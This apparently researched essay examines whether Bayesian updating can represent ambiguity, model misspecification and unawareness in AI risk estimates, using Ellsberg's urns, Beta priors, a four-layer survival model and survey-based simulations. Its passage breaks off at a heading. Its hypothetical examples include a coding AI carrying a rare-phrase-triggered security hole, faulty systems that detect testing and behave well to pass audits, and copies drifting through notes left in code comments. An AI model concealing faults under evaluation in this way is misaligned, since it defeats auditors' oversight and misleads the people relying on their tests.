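# Can Bayesian updating represent ambiguity and missing models in AI risk?

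## What Bayesian updating is, and the kinds of uncertainty about AI

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. A person who follows it assigns a probability to every possibility that concerns her and recalculates those probabilities by a fixed formula when she learns something new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes and now have followers in many areas of philosophy and science. Precise Bayesianism is the view that rational belief always takes the form of a single probability function revised by this rule.

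In arguments about advanced AI, researchers and commentators give estimates of p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A Bayesian can explain what such a number means and how it should change with new evidence. Critics reply that the evidence about future AI is too limited to determine a number, and that the list of things that could go wrong is probably incomplete. Judging these objections requires understanding how Bayesian updating works.

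### A worked update

Take a company that wants to release an AI system for writing software. The system may have a hidden fault, say a tendency to leave a security hole in the code whenever a request contains some rare phrase. The company's auditors have a test that raises an alarm for 80% of faulty systems and, mistakenly, for 5% of sound ones. They also know from earlier releases that one system in ten has such a fault. (All the figures are invented.)

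The auditors begin with a state space, the list of mutually exclusive possibilities they will assign probabilities to. There are four, because the system is either faulty or sound and the alarm either goes off or stays silent. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, which here is 10% for a fault. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For silence, it is 20% if the system is faulty and 95% if it is sound. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives the first column of figures below.

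| State | Before the test | After silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm | 0.080 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Faulty, silence | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Sound, alarm | 0.045 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sound, silence | 0.855 | 0.977 | 0 |

Now the auditors run the test and hear no alarm. Two of the four states drop out, and the two that remain have a total probability of 0.875. Dividing each by 0.875 makes them sum to 1 again, and the probability of a fault falls from 10% to about 2.3%. An alarm would have raised it to 64%. Bayes' theorem puts the calculation in one line, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

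P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.875. Nobody disputes the theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). Conditionalization is the further claim that a rational person who learns E and nothing more replaces her probability for H with her earlier probability for H given E.

To decide whether to release the system, the company needs both probabilities and utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose releasing a sound system is worth 10, releasing a faulty one is worth −100, and withholding the system is worth 0. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Before the test, release has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the company should withhold the system. After a silent test,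 the expected utility of release rises to about 7.5, so the company should release it. Release is the better option when the probability of a fault is below one in eleven, or about 9.1%.

Leonard Savage published the best-known defence of this procedure in 1954. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) describes how Savage started from a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state. He proved that if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as though she had exactly one probability function and maximised expected utility. The proof starts from a given list of states, which Savage assumed covered every contingency relevant to the decision.

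### Risk, ambiguity, misspecification and unawareness

The example so far involves only risk, because the auditors know the probabilities but not the outcome. Frank Knight in 1921 and John Maynard Keynes in 1937 distinguished risk from uncertainty in the strict sense, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) traces the modern distinction to these two economists.

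Later economists divided the unknown part further. *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) treats ambiguity and misspecification as separate concerns. *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2017) describes risk as uncertainty within a model, ambiguity as uncertainty across models, and misspecification as uncertainty about models. A model here is a probability distribution over the states, such as the first column of the table.

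Ambiguity is uncertainty about which distribution in a trusted set is the right one. It enters the example if the auditors have no record of earlier releases and must rely on two outside experts, one of whom puts the prior for a fault at 2% and the other at 20%. The auditors trust that one of the experts is right but cannot tell which. Before the test, the company would release the system under the 2% prior and withhold it under the 20% prior. If the test is silent, the two probabilities fall to 0.4% and 5%. Both are below the 9.1% threshold, so the company can release the system without finding out which expert was right. This kind of ambiguity, which Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems made famous in 1961, does not always affect a decision, and sometimes a modest amount of evidence is enough to stop it from doing so.

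Misspecification means that none of the models under consideration is right. For example, faulty systems might detect when they are being tested and behave well, so that the alarm goes off for only 5% of them, the same rate as for sound systems. Silence would then be worthless as evidence, and the experts' figures of 0.4% and 5% would both be wrong even if one expert had the correct prior. Hansen (2023), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, separates doubts about the prior from doubts about the likelihood in much this way. Auditors who knew of the trick would correct the likelihood. The difficulty, as Hansen and Marinacci explain, is that people will repair a model if they know precisely what is wrong with it, but may have little useful to say about the decision if they allow for too many ways of being wrong.

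The difference between ambiguity and misspecification depends partly on how a person regards her own models. According to Formenti, someone who faces only ambiguity expects that enough evidence would concentrate her beliefs on one of the models she already has, whereas someone who fears misspecification does not count on this.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat the layers differently. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), Aydogan, Berger and colleagues offered 125 university students bets worth €20 or nothing on the colour of a card drawn from a deck of black and red cards. In the ambiguous version, the students knew that the deck had one of two compositions, for example 25% or 75% black, but not how probable each was. In the misspecified version, they knew only that there was at least a 50% chance that one of the two compositions was right, so the deck might have had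 a different mix. On average, the students were willing to give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid the ambiguity and a further 5.3% to avoid the misspecification. The experiment doesn't show whether these attitudes are rational.

A more basic problem than any of these arises when the list of states is incomplete. Unawareness means that nobody has conceived of a possibility, so it is missing from the state space. Suppose the system leaves notes in the comments of the programs it writes, later copies read the notes, and the copies' behaviour slowly drifts as a result. If none of the auditors has thought of this, no row of the table describes it. They have assigned it no probability, so it would be misleading to say that they give it a probability of zero. Conditionalization cannot repair the omission, since it only redistributes probability among the states already listed. Grossi uses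 the term state-space uncertainty for doubt about whether the list is complete. The drifting copies are an example of an unmodelled failure mode, a way an AI system could cause serious harm that the risk analysis does not list. Any such example has to be invented or retrospective, because describing a possibility puts it on the list.

### Recording, choosing and learning

Precise Bayesianism has several rivals, and it helps to judge them all by the same three tests. The first, recording, is whether one can tell the state of the evidence from the formalism's representation. The second, choosing, is whether the formalism guides a decision between the options. The third, learning, is whether the representation improves as data come in.

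Uncertainty is hard to record as a single probability because evidence varies in more than one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) separates the weight of evidence, meaning how much there is, from its balance, meaning how far it favours one hypothesis over another. Evidence may be balanced because there is hardly any, or because there is plenty and it conflicts. A prior of 10% is the same number whether it rests on a thousand earlier releases or on a hunch. In a 1957 message to the philosopher Karl Popper, which Hansen quotes, Savage wrote that he would gladly adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision but despaired of finding one.

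Choosing is awkward when a person has no preference between the options. She may be indifferent, having judged them equally good, or undecided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a small improvement to one option can tell these apart, because it breaks a tie between equals but may well leave an undecided person undecided. A company with priors of 2% and 20% and no test result could be undecided in this way. If releasing the system were worth 11 rather than 10, release would still be the better choice on one expert's figure and the worse choice on the other's.

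So a formalism can pass one test and fail another. The single prior of 10% always yields a decision but does not show what it is based on. The pair of priors shows the experts' disagreement but, before the test, does not settle whether to release. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the decision maker two sets of preferences. One represents what she can genuinely rank and may leave some options uncompared. The other governs what she does and compares every option, because she must eventually choose.

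Bayesian updating can go wrong even when the decision that follows seems easy. If auditors test the earlier example's faulty system, which behaves well under observation, they may hear no alarm in three tests. If they treat the results as independent and assume that a faulty system sets off the alarm 80% of the time, they will conclude that the probability of a fault has fallen from 10% to about 0.1%. The case for release will then look overwhelming. They have applied Bayes' theorem correctly but used the wrong likelihood. The correct one would have left the probability at 10%, because this kind of faulty system passes the test as often as a sound one.

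### A four-layer model of AI catastrophe

The hidden fault is a toy. For a case with real stakes, and still simple enough to work by hand, one can turn to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, an article by three philosophers in the 2025 volume of the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They describe four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody ever manages to build an extremely powerful AI system.
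- Cultural plateau: humanity outlaws the research that would lead to such systems.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems emerge, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity within a few thousand years only if all four layers fail. "Destroys" here covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

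Number the layers 1 to 4 in the order of the list, and write F₁ to F₄ for their failures and D for destruction. The probability of destruction is then

P(D) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃)

Each factor is the probability that a layer fails given that all the earlier ones have failed. The formula applies the definition of conditional probability repeatedly, and it does not require the layers to be independent. Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to four coin tosses in which humanity tosses the next coin only if the last one landed tails, and perishes if all four land tails. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

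The product is very sensitive to its inputs. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of success gets about a 66% chance of destruction, while an optimist who gives each layer 90% gets 0.01%. A ninefold difference in each layer's chance of failure becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who puts each layer's chance of success between 5% and 25%. They report a range for destruction of roughly 24% to 81%, although the lower end should be about 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who is 80% confident in a plateau of either kind must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk no higher than 5%.

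A Bayesian can update this model just as the auditors updated theirs. If she concludes from new AI research that a technical plateau has only a 10% chance, and the research has no bearing on the other three factors, P(D) rises from 6.25% to 11.25%. This calculation treats the four inputs as known probabilities, like the biases of four coins. But experts disagree about all four, which is ambiguity. The conditional probabilities may also be wrong in ways that none of the experts suspects, which is misspecification.

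The list of layers may also be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding an entry for "other survival stories". This entry is a catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on the list is true, and Grossi doubts that anyone could sensibly assign it a probability. The 6.25% estimate would be too high if the list omits a way for humanity to survive. An overlooked way for AI to do harm would probably make it too low, because alignment or oversight could then fail in a way that the 50% estimates for those layers may not account for.

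Two people could both arrive at 6.25% by assigning 50% to each of four layers. One might have studied each layer for years and found the considerations evenly matched, while the other wrote down 50% four times because they had no idea. Both have a probability function that they can revise by conditionalization. Can a Bayesian represent the difference between them, and the possibility that both are working from the wrong list of possibilities? If another formalism does this better, can they still use it to make decisions and learn from evidence?

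## Ellsberg's urns and the meaning of ambiguity

Other things being equal, a Bayesian expects the two people who arrived at 6.25% to make the same choices, however different their evidence. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, challenged Savage's axioms with a problem he described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In this problem, the quality of the evidence affects people's choices in a way that no single probability function can reproduce.

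### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person can win $100 by betting correctly on the colour of a ball drawn at random. She faces two separate choices, one between betting on red and betting on blue, and the other between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "blue or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Blue | Yellow | Chance of winning |
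|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | $100 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know.

Suppose such a person assigns probabilities r, b and y to the three colours and maximises expected utility. Let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0, so that the expected utility of a bet is the probability of winning it.

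1. She prefers red to blue, so r > b.
2. She prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", so b + y > r + y.
3. Subtracting y from both sides gives b > r, which contradicts line 1.

The argument does not depend on r being 1/3 or on the size of the prize. Risk aversion cannot explain the choices, because all four bets have the same two outcomes. Assigning probabilities to the 61 possible numbers of blue balls cannot explain them either, because these average out to a single value of b. Someone who thinks that b is 1/3 will be indifferent in both choices. Someone who suspects that only 20 balls are blue will prefer red in the first choice and "red or yellow" in the second. The reverse pattern, blue together with "red or yellow", leads to the same kind of contradiction, though Ellsberg observed it less often.

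These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom requiring that a person's ranking of two acts not depend on states in which both acts have the same consequence. Yellow is such a state, because both bets lose on yellow in one choice and both win on it in the other. Without the yellow column of the table, the bet on red is identical to the bet on "red or yellow", and the bet on blue is identical to the bet on "blue or yellow". So anyone who prefers red to blue should also prefer "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow".

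The principle's appeal to Savage is easy to understand. If a person would prefer one act on learning that the ball was not yellow, and would be indifferent between them on learning that it was, then not knowing the colour seems no reason to change that preference. But the payoff on yellow also affects how much she knows about each bet. A bet on blue has an unknown chance of winning, and adding a prize for yellow turns it into a bet on exactly 60 of the 90 balls, whatever the mix of blue and yellow.

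According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Katie Steele has objected to the idea that the person has a precise probability for blue and is merely bad at reporting it. If that were so, she argues, some probability function would fit the person's choices, but none does.

### How common the pattern is

Ellsberg put his questions to colleagues and seminar audiences as hypothetical choices. He called the pattern very frequent but gave no percentages. Researchers have since used his basic design in hundreds of experiments, according to Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1992 review by Camerer and Weber for the view that the pattern is robust, though by no means universal. It adds that experiments by Binmore and colleagues (2012) and Voorhoeve and colleagues (2016) suggest the pattern is rarer than people usually think.

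Most participants in such studies have been Western university students, but Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested 80 people from 49 countries attending the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. They used "policymaker" broadly. Forty-three were negotiators, and the rest included researchers and representatives of campaign groups. In a second experiment, they tested 189 students.

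The design came from another of Ellsberg's problems, which has two urns. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. Participants compared it with three alternatives, each time choosing a colour to bet on and an urn to draw from. They could also say they were indifferent between the urns. A correct bet was worth €15 to the students and €50 to the policymakers, one in 50 of whom would play for real money.

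| Alternative to the 50–50 urn | Policymakers who preferred the 50–50 urn | Students who preferred the 50–50 urn |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss makes the urn all red or all black | 30% | 17% |
| One expert says all red, another says all black | 51% | 62% |
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 57.5% | 70% |

A precise Bayesian has no reason to prefer the 50–50 urn to any of these, because she must give at least one of the two colours in the other urn a probability of 50% or more, and she can bet on that colour. Most participants in both groups still preferred the 50–50 urn to the unknown mix. Of the policymakers, 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred the unknown mix, so 42.5% were not averse to ambiguity.

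The coin toss helps rule out the explanation that people calculate badly. An urn that is all red or all black on the toss of a coin gives a 50% chance of winning, but seeing this takes a little thought. Of the 133 students who avoided the unknown mix, 93 treated the coin-toss urn as equal to the 50–50 urn. The policymakers' choices are less clear, since only 22 of the 46 who avoided the unknown mix did the same.

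Professional training does not seem to remove the aversion. Aydogan and colleagues repeated their card experiment at an actuaries' congress in Berlin with 84 risk professionals, who had an average of 13 years' experience, and raised the prize to €200. The professionals were not averse, on average, to two-stage risks with known probabilities, but they would give up about 13% of their expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and misspecification together, compared with 10.5% among the students.

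These results concern bets that give people a fair chance of winning money. An AI catastrophe would be a loss, and many people think it is unlikely. Kocher and colleagues point out that a lot of economic theory applies ambiguity aversion to unlikely events and losses, although people's attitudes to ambiguity may differ in those cases. A preference for known odds in a 50–50 bet is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to an unclear chance of disaster.

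### Whether the pattern is reasonable

Savage asked readers to consider whether they wanted to follow his axioms; he did not claim that people already did. Ellsberg therefore looked for people who understood that their choices broke an axiom and still wanted to keep those choices. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg tested him, broke them and stood by their choices.

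Ellsberg thought these people were responding to something other than how likely an outcome was and how much they wanted it. He called it ambiguity, a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. It determines how confident she is in her estimate of the probabilities. Ellsberg argued that she cannot express this confidence by adjusting the estimate, because the estimate should already reflect any evidence about which colour is more likely. She can give red and blue the same probability while recognising that she knows the number of red balls but is guessing the number of blue ones.

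Ellsberg used "ambiguity" more broadly than economists later did. The two meanings are equivalent for the urn, because the trusted set of distributions consists of the 61 possible mixtures.

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have also defended ambiguity-averse choices. As Berger and Bosetti summarise the argument, someone who makes such choices may be able to think in probabilities but recognises that expected utility theory requires more information than she has. A Bayesian could answer that setting b at 1/3 only treats two colours alike when nothing favours either, and doesn't imply that 30 of the balls are blue. The two sides disagree over whether having no reason to distinguish blue from yellow is a good enough reason to treat blue like red, about which a person knows much more.

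In other work, Gilboa and colleagues distinguished two senses of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Ellsberg's persistent violators kept breaking the sure-thing principle after hearing the case for it, so their choices pass the weaker, subjective test, although the choices of someone who was merely stubborn would pass it too.

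Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, felt drawn to the pattern and guilty about it. He tried to show what was wrong with it by adding a coin toss. Under plan A, a person bets on red if the coin lands heads and on "blue or yellow" if it lands tails. Under plan B, she bets on blue if it lands heads and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. The plans are equally good, because each wins with a probability of one half whatever the colour of the ball. If the ball is red, plan A wins on heads and plan B wins on tails. But someone with the usual preferences likes plan A's bet better whichever way the coin lands, so it seems she should prefer plan A.

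Ellsberg replied in his doctoral thesis that either the coin changed the problem or the preference Raiffa thought compelling was not compelling. He had some reason to say so, because the coin removes the ambiguity from each plan as a whole, but the ambiguity returns once the coin has landed and the person is holding a bet on blue. The reply is a weaker defence of the choices made by Berger and Bosetti's participants, who could choose their colour. Any of them could have chosen it by tossing a coin, which would have given them exactly a 50% chance of winning from the urn with the unknown mix. Ellsberg had seen this possibility, and noted that his own two-urn questions never let people choose both a colour and an urn.

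In 2009, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein rejected the defence of ambiguity aversion altogether. They explained the pattern as a habit that people bring from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet may know more about it than they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a simple game-theoretic model with precise probabilities can yield Ellsberg's choices once it includes this suspicion. Suppose that a person who is offered a bet on blue suspects that the urn contains only 15 blue balls, but if she is offered "red or yellow", she suspects that it contains only 15 yellow ones. Red then has a 1/3 chance of winning, against 1/6 for blue, and "blue or yellow" has a 2/3 chance, against 1/2 for "red or yellow". There is no contradiction, because she treats each offer as evidence about the urn, so lines 1 and 2 of the proof now use different values of b and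 y.

Some experiments leave little room for suspicion. In the student experiment by Aydogan and colleagues, a collaborator who was not in the room prepared the decks in advance, and participants chose their own winning colour and could inspect the cards afterwards. Nobody can load a deck against a colour that hasn't been chosen yet, but the students still paid to avoid ambiguity, so they probably had not worked out a reason to distrust the experimenter. This result is less of a problem for Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account, since people often follow a habit even when the reason for it is absent.

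Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argued that ambiguity aversion can lead a person to avoid information. In the urn example, a cautious person prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Before she commits, someone offers to tell her, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, she must choose between red, whose chance is then between 1/3 and 1, and blue, whose chance is between 0 and 2/3. She will probably switch to red, which in effect leaves her with "red or yellow", the bet she liked less, so she may prefer not to be told. She could avoid this by resolving in advance to stick with "blue or yellow", but she would have to keep to that plan even after red looked better to her.

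These arguments count more strongly against the pattern as a general policy than as a response to a single choice. A company that sometimes preferred to go without free test results would have a poor policy for AI safety. But Ellsberg's point about recording holds whether or not the choices are rational. Someone who sets b at 1/3 and obeys every axiom still has better grounds for her probability of red than for her probability of blue, and the two numbers do not show this difference.

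### Two AI systems with the same estimated failure rate

Suppose a company needs an AI system for one critical job and has two candidates. The older system has done 20,000 similar jobs and failed at 200 of them, a rate of 1%. The newer system has a different design and a short test record. The best estimate of its failure rate is also 1%, but the company's engineers could defend any figure from almost zero to 3%. If the systems are alike in every other way, a precise Bayesian is indifferent between them.

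Choosing the older system doesn't by itself break any axiom. An outsider who saw only that choice could suppose that the company put the newer system's failure rate above 1%. Identifying an Ellsberg-type preference requires a second choice. Suppose the company can also take one of two free contracts. One pays €1 million if the older system fails a demonstration, and the other pays the same amount if the newer system does. Nothing else depends on the demonstration, and each system is as likely to fail it as to fail the job. If the company strictly prefers the older system for the job and also strictly prefers the contract that pays if the older system fails, no pair of failure probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that the older system is less likely to fail than the newer one and the second implies that it is more likely to.

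A company with such a preference will accept a somewhat higher expected failure rate in exchange for a known one. Ellsberg found that many people still bet on the known urn when its share of winning balls fell from 50 to 49 in 100. Similarly, the company might choose the older system even if its measured failure rate were 1.2%. Over 10,000 such decisions, each about a different pair of systems, it could expect 120 failures instead of 100 if its estimates for the newer systems were right on average. Ellsberg would defend the choice by arguing that the company has little reason to trust that its estimates are right on average, and that it is sensible to give some weight to the worst rate that looks reasonable.

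The example involves only one job because, over many jobs, ordinary risk aversion could also explain choosing the older system. Over 1,000 jobs, the older system will fail about ten times. If the newer system's true failure rate is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it will fail either never or about 20 times. A Bayesian who considers 20 failures more than twice as bad as ten will then choose the older system without being averse to ambiguity.

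The buyer may also be in the position of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suspicious bettor. If the newer system comes from an outside developer that decides which test results to publish, she should raise her estimate above 1%, which is ordinary Bayesian reasoning about a seller who knows more than she does.

Ellsberg expected caution of this kind to favour familiar activities over innovations, and he cited the results of research and development as something likely to seem ambiguous. He also warned that confidence in the familiar option could be mistaken, because people may be overlooking "some treacherous possibilities". The older system's 1% is a reliable guide only if the next job is like the previous 20,000 and the company has counted every kind of failure that matters.

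The urn has no such difficulty, because everyone knows that the ball will be red, blue or yellow and that one of the 61 possible mixtures must be right. Anyone could find out which by drawing enough balls and replacing each one. Aydogan and colleagues make a similar point about Ellsberg's two-colour urn, which leaves out misspecification because it fully specifies the possible distributions. The range from almost zero to 3% for the newer AI system, by contrast, covers only failures that the engineers know how to recognise. A count of failed jobs could entirely miss an unmodelled failure mode such as the drifting copies. The equivalent would be an urn that also held green balls, with no payoff specified for green in any of the four bets.

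## Probabilities of probabilities: what a single Bayesian model records

A Bayesian who is unsure of a probability can assign probabilities to its possible values. In the example of the AI system that writes software, one expert put the prior for a hidden fault at 2% and the other at 20%. If the auditors think each expert is equally likely to be right, they can give each figure a probability of one half. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it has probabilities at two levels. It is the Bayesian's best answer to the complaint that a single number doesn't show how little she knows.

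### Why a single bet depends only on the average

The company still needs one probability of a fault to decide whether to release the system. It gets this by averaging: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. Since 11% is above the 9.1% threshold, the company should withhold the system. In general, if P₁, P₂ and so on are the candidate probability functions, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities that each is the right one, then

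P(A) = q₁ × P₁(A) + q₂ × P₂(A) + …

*Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg 2013), written in the 1980s, explains that anyone who departs from this formula will bet against herself. Suppose the auditors keep their even split between the experts but use 6% as their probability of a fault. They will then sell a ticket for €6 that pays €100 if the system is faulty. They will also buy a ticket for €1 that pays €100 if the system is faulty and the first expert is right, and another for €10 that pays €100 if it is faulty and the second expert is right. Together, the two tickets they buy pay the same as the one they sell, so they lose €5 whatever happens.

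Kyburg concludes that the second level adds nothing conceptually. The two levels amount to one probability function over pairs of a candidate function and an outcome, so a hierarchical model is still a form of Precise Bayesianism, with a larger state space. Judea Pearl goes further in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) and denies that probabilities of probabilities contribute anything to representing uncertainty.

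Averaging settles the company's decision, but only because the auditors weighted the experts equally. If they thought the first expert was more than 61% likely to be right, the average would fall below 9.1% and the company should release the system. The auditors may have no better evidence for 50% than for 61%.

Savage acknowledged that people feel sure of some probabilities and unsure of others. According to Kyburg, Savage thought this feeling was useful only when someone's probabilities contradicted one another and she had to decide which to change. Economists who want the feeling to affect a single bet must use a rule that doesn't average the possible probabilities into one, such as the smooth ambiguity rule.

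### Two priors with a mean of 1%

The second level matters once more evidence can arrive. For example, the newer of the two AI systems that the company compared has an estimated failure rate of 1%. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a rate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its density at a failure rate θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a / (a + b). If the tests are independent, each failure adds 1 to a and each clean test adds 1 to b. The sum a + b therefore works like a count of past tests, real or imaginary.

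Suppose an engineer starts with Beta(1, 99). Her mean is 1%, and she is about 95% sure that the rate is below 3%, which fits the range the company's engineers could defend. A newcomer who knows much less starts with Beta(0.01, 0.99). Her mean is also 1%, but her parameters add up to 1 rather than 100. The older system's record of 200 failures in 20,000 jobs corresponds roughly to Beta(200, 19,800).

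| Prior | a + b | Mean before testing | After 1,000 clean tests | After a failure on the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: Beta(200, 19,800) | 20,000 | 1% | 0.95% | 1.005% |
| Engineer: Beta(1, 99) | 100 | 1% | 0.09% | 2% |
| Newcomer: Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 50% |

The last column looks sensible, since a person with little evidence should take an early failure seriously. The column for clean tests is odder, because the newcomer knew less than the engineer and saw the same 1,000 results, yet she now thinks the system is about 90 times safer than the engineer does.

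The shape of the newcomer's prior explains this result. Before any test, she is about 87% sure that the system fails less than once in a million jobs, and she puts the probability of a failure rate above 10% at about 2%. The engineer considers both possibilities very unlikely. The newcomer therefore expects 1,000 clean tests with a probability of 93%, against 9% for the engineer, and a clean run mostly confirms what she already believed. Someone who really knew nothing about the system should not be 87% sure of so low a rate. A prior with a small a + b is easy to move, but it is not necessarily neutral, and a developer could get a more reassuring figure from the same tests by claiming to know less at the start.

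The newcomer's estimate of 0.001% is also more sensitive to new evidence. A failure on test 1,001 would raise it a hundredfold, to 0.1%, but would only double the engineer's estimate, to 0.18%.

### Weight of evidence and resilience

The newcomer lacks what Keynes called weight. He observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it increases the weight of the argument, giving us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". In the Beta example, the mean gives the balance of the evidence and a + b gives its weight, which grows with every test whatever the result. The spread of the distribution is a worse guide to weight. A failure on the first test raises the standard deviation of the newcomer's distribution from 7 to 29 percentage points, even though she has more evidence than before.

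The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a way for a precise Bayesian to record the weight of evidence without a new formalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a probability is resilient if it changes little in response to new evidence, and probabilities based on weighty evidence tend to be resilient. Conditional probabilities show how resilient a probability is. For example, the engineer and the newcomer give the same probability to a failure on the first test, but different probabilities to a second failure given the first.

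This partly answers the puzzle of the two people who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 6.25%. Their probability functions differ, so the same evidence can move them by different amounts. After reading a new result about alignment, the one who studied the four layers for years might raise the probability for one layer from 50% to 52%, while the one who guessed might raise it to 80%.

However, resilience does not justify Ellsberg's choices. A precise Bayesian who gives red and blue the same probability in the three-colour urn can have a much more resilient probability for red than for blue. But a single bet pays out before she can learn anything, so the difference gives her no reason to prefer red. A decision rule could give extra weight to resilient probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would depart from orthodox Bayesianism as much as its rivals do.

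Low resilience may even count in favour of an option when a person can learn before choosing. Suppose the company can run one free test on the newer system and then choose between it and the older one, whose failure rate is known to be 1%. It will pick the newer system after a clean test and the older one after a failure. This lowers the expected failure rate on the job from 1% to 0.99% under the engineer's prior, and to about 0.5% under the newcomer's. A Bayesian would therefore favour the option with the unclear odds, unlike most of Ellsberg's subjects, who preferred known odds.

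In a thesis on resilience, Donskov concludes more generally that people with the same probabilities and utilities may be right to decide differently if they can investigate first. The online reference entry *credal resilience*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, likewise links low resilience to a higher value of information.

### Spreading uncertainty over the steps to catastrophe

Estimates of AI catastrophe usually multiply several unknown quantities, such as failure rates, and the product is easy to misread. Suppose someone thinks that each of Cappelen and colleagues' four layers of safety has either a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, that the two are equally likely, and that the layers are independent. There are then 16 equally likely combinations of failure rates.

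| Layers with a 90% chance of failing | Combinations | Probability of destruction | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | under 0.01 points |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% | 0.02 points |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% | 0.30 points |
| 3 | 4 | 7.29% | 1.82 points |
| 4 | 1 | 65.61% | 4.10 points |

The mean risk is still 6.25%, the same as for four layers at 50% each. But the risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations, and one combination accounts for about two-thirds of the mean.

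In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates applied the same idea to survey data. He took a six-step path to catastrophe from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each step was, assuming that the earlier steps had happened and that somebody had built artificial general intelligence. The average estimates ranged from 57% for AI becoming powerful enough to disempower humanity permanently to 97.2% for strong incentives to build and use such systems. Multiplying the six averages gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe.

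Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has found no sign of aliens. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. A low answer at one step makes the product low, and high answers at other steps can't offset it, because multiplying by even 100% doesn't raise the product.

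Bates's headline figure was a geometric mean of about 1.6%, calculated by converting each probability into odds, averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back. He emphasized the distribution more than this figure, and argued that funders should prepare separate strategies for a low-risk and a high-risk world and spend more on finding out which one we are in. The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, though Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

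### The dispute over the geometric mean

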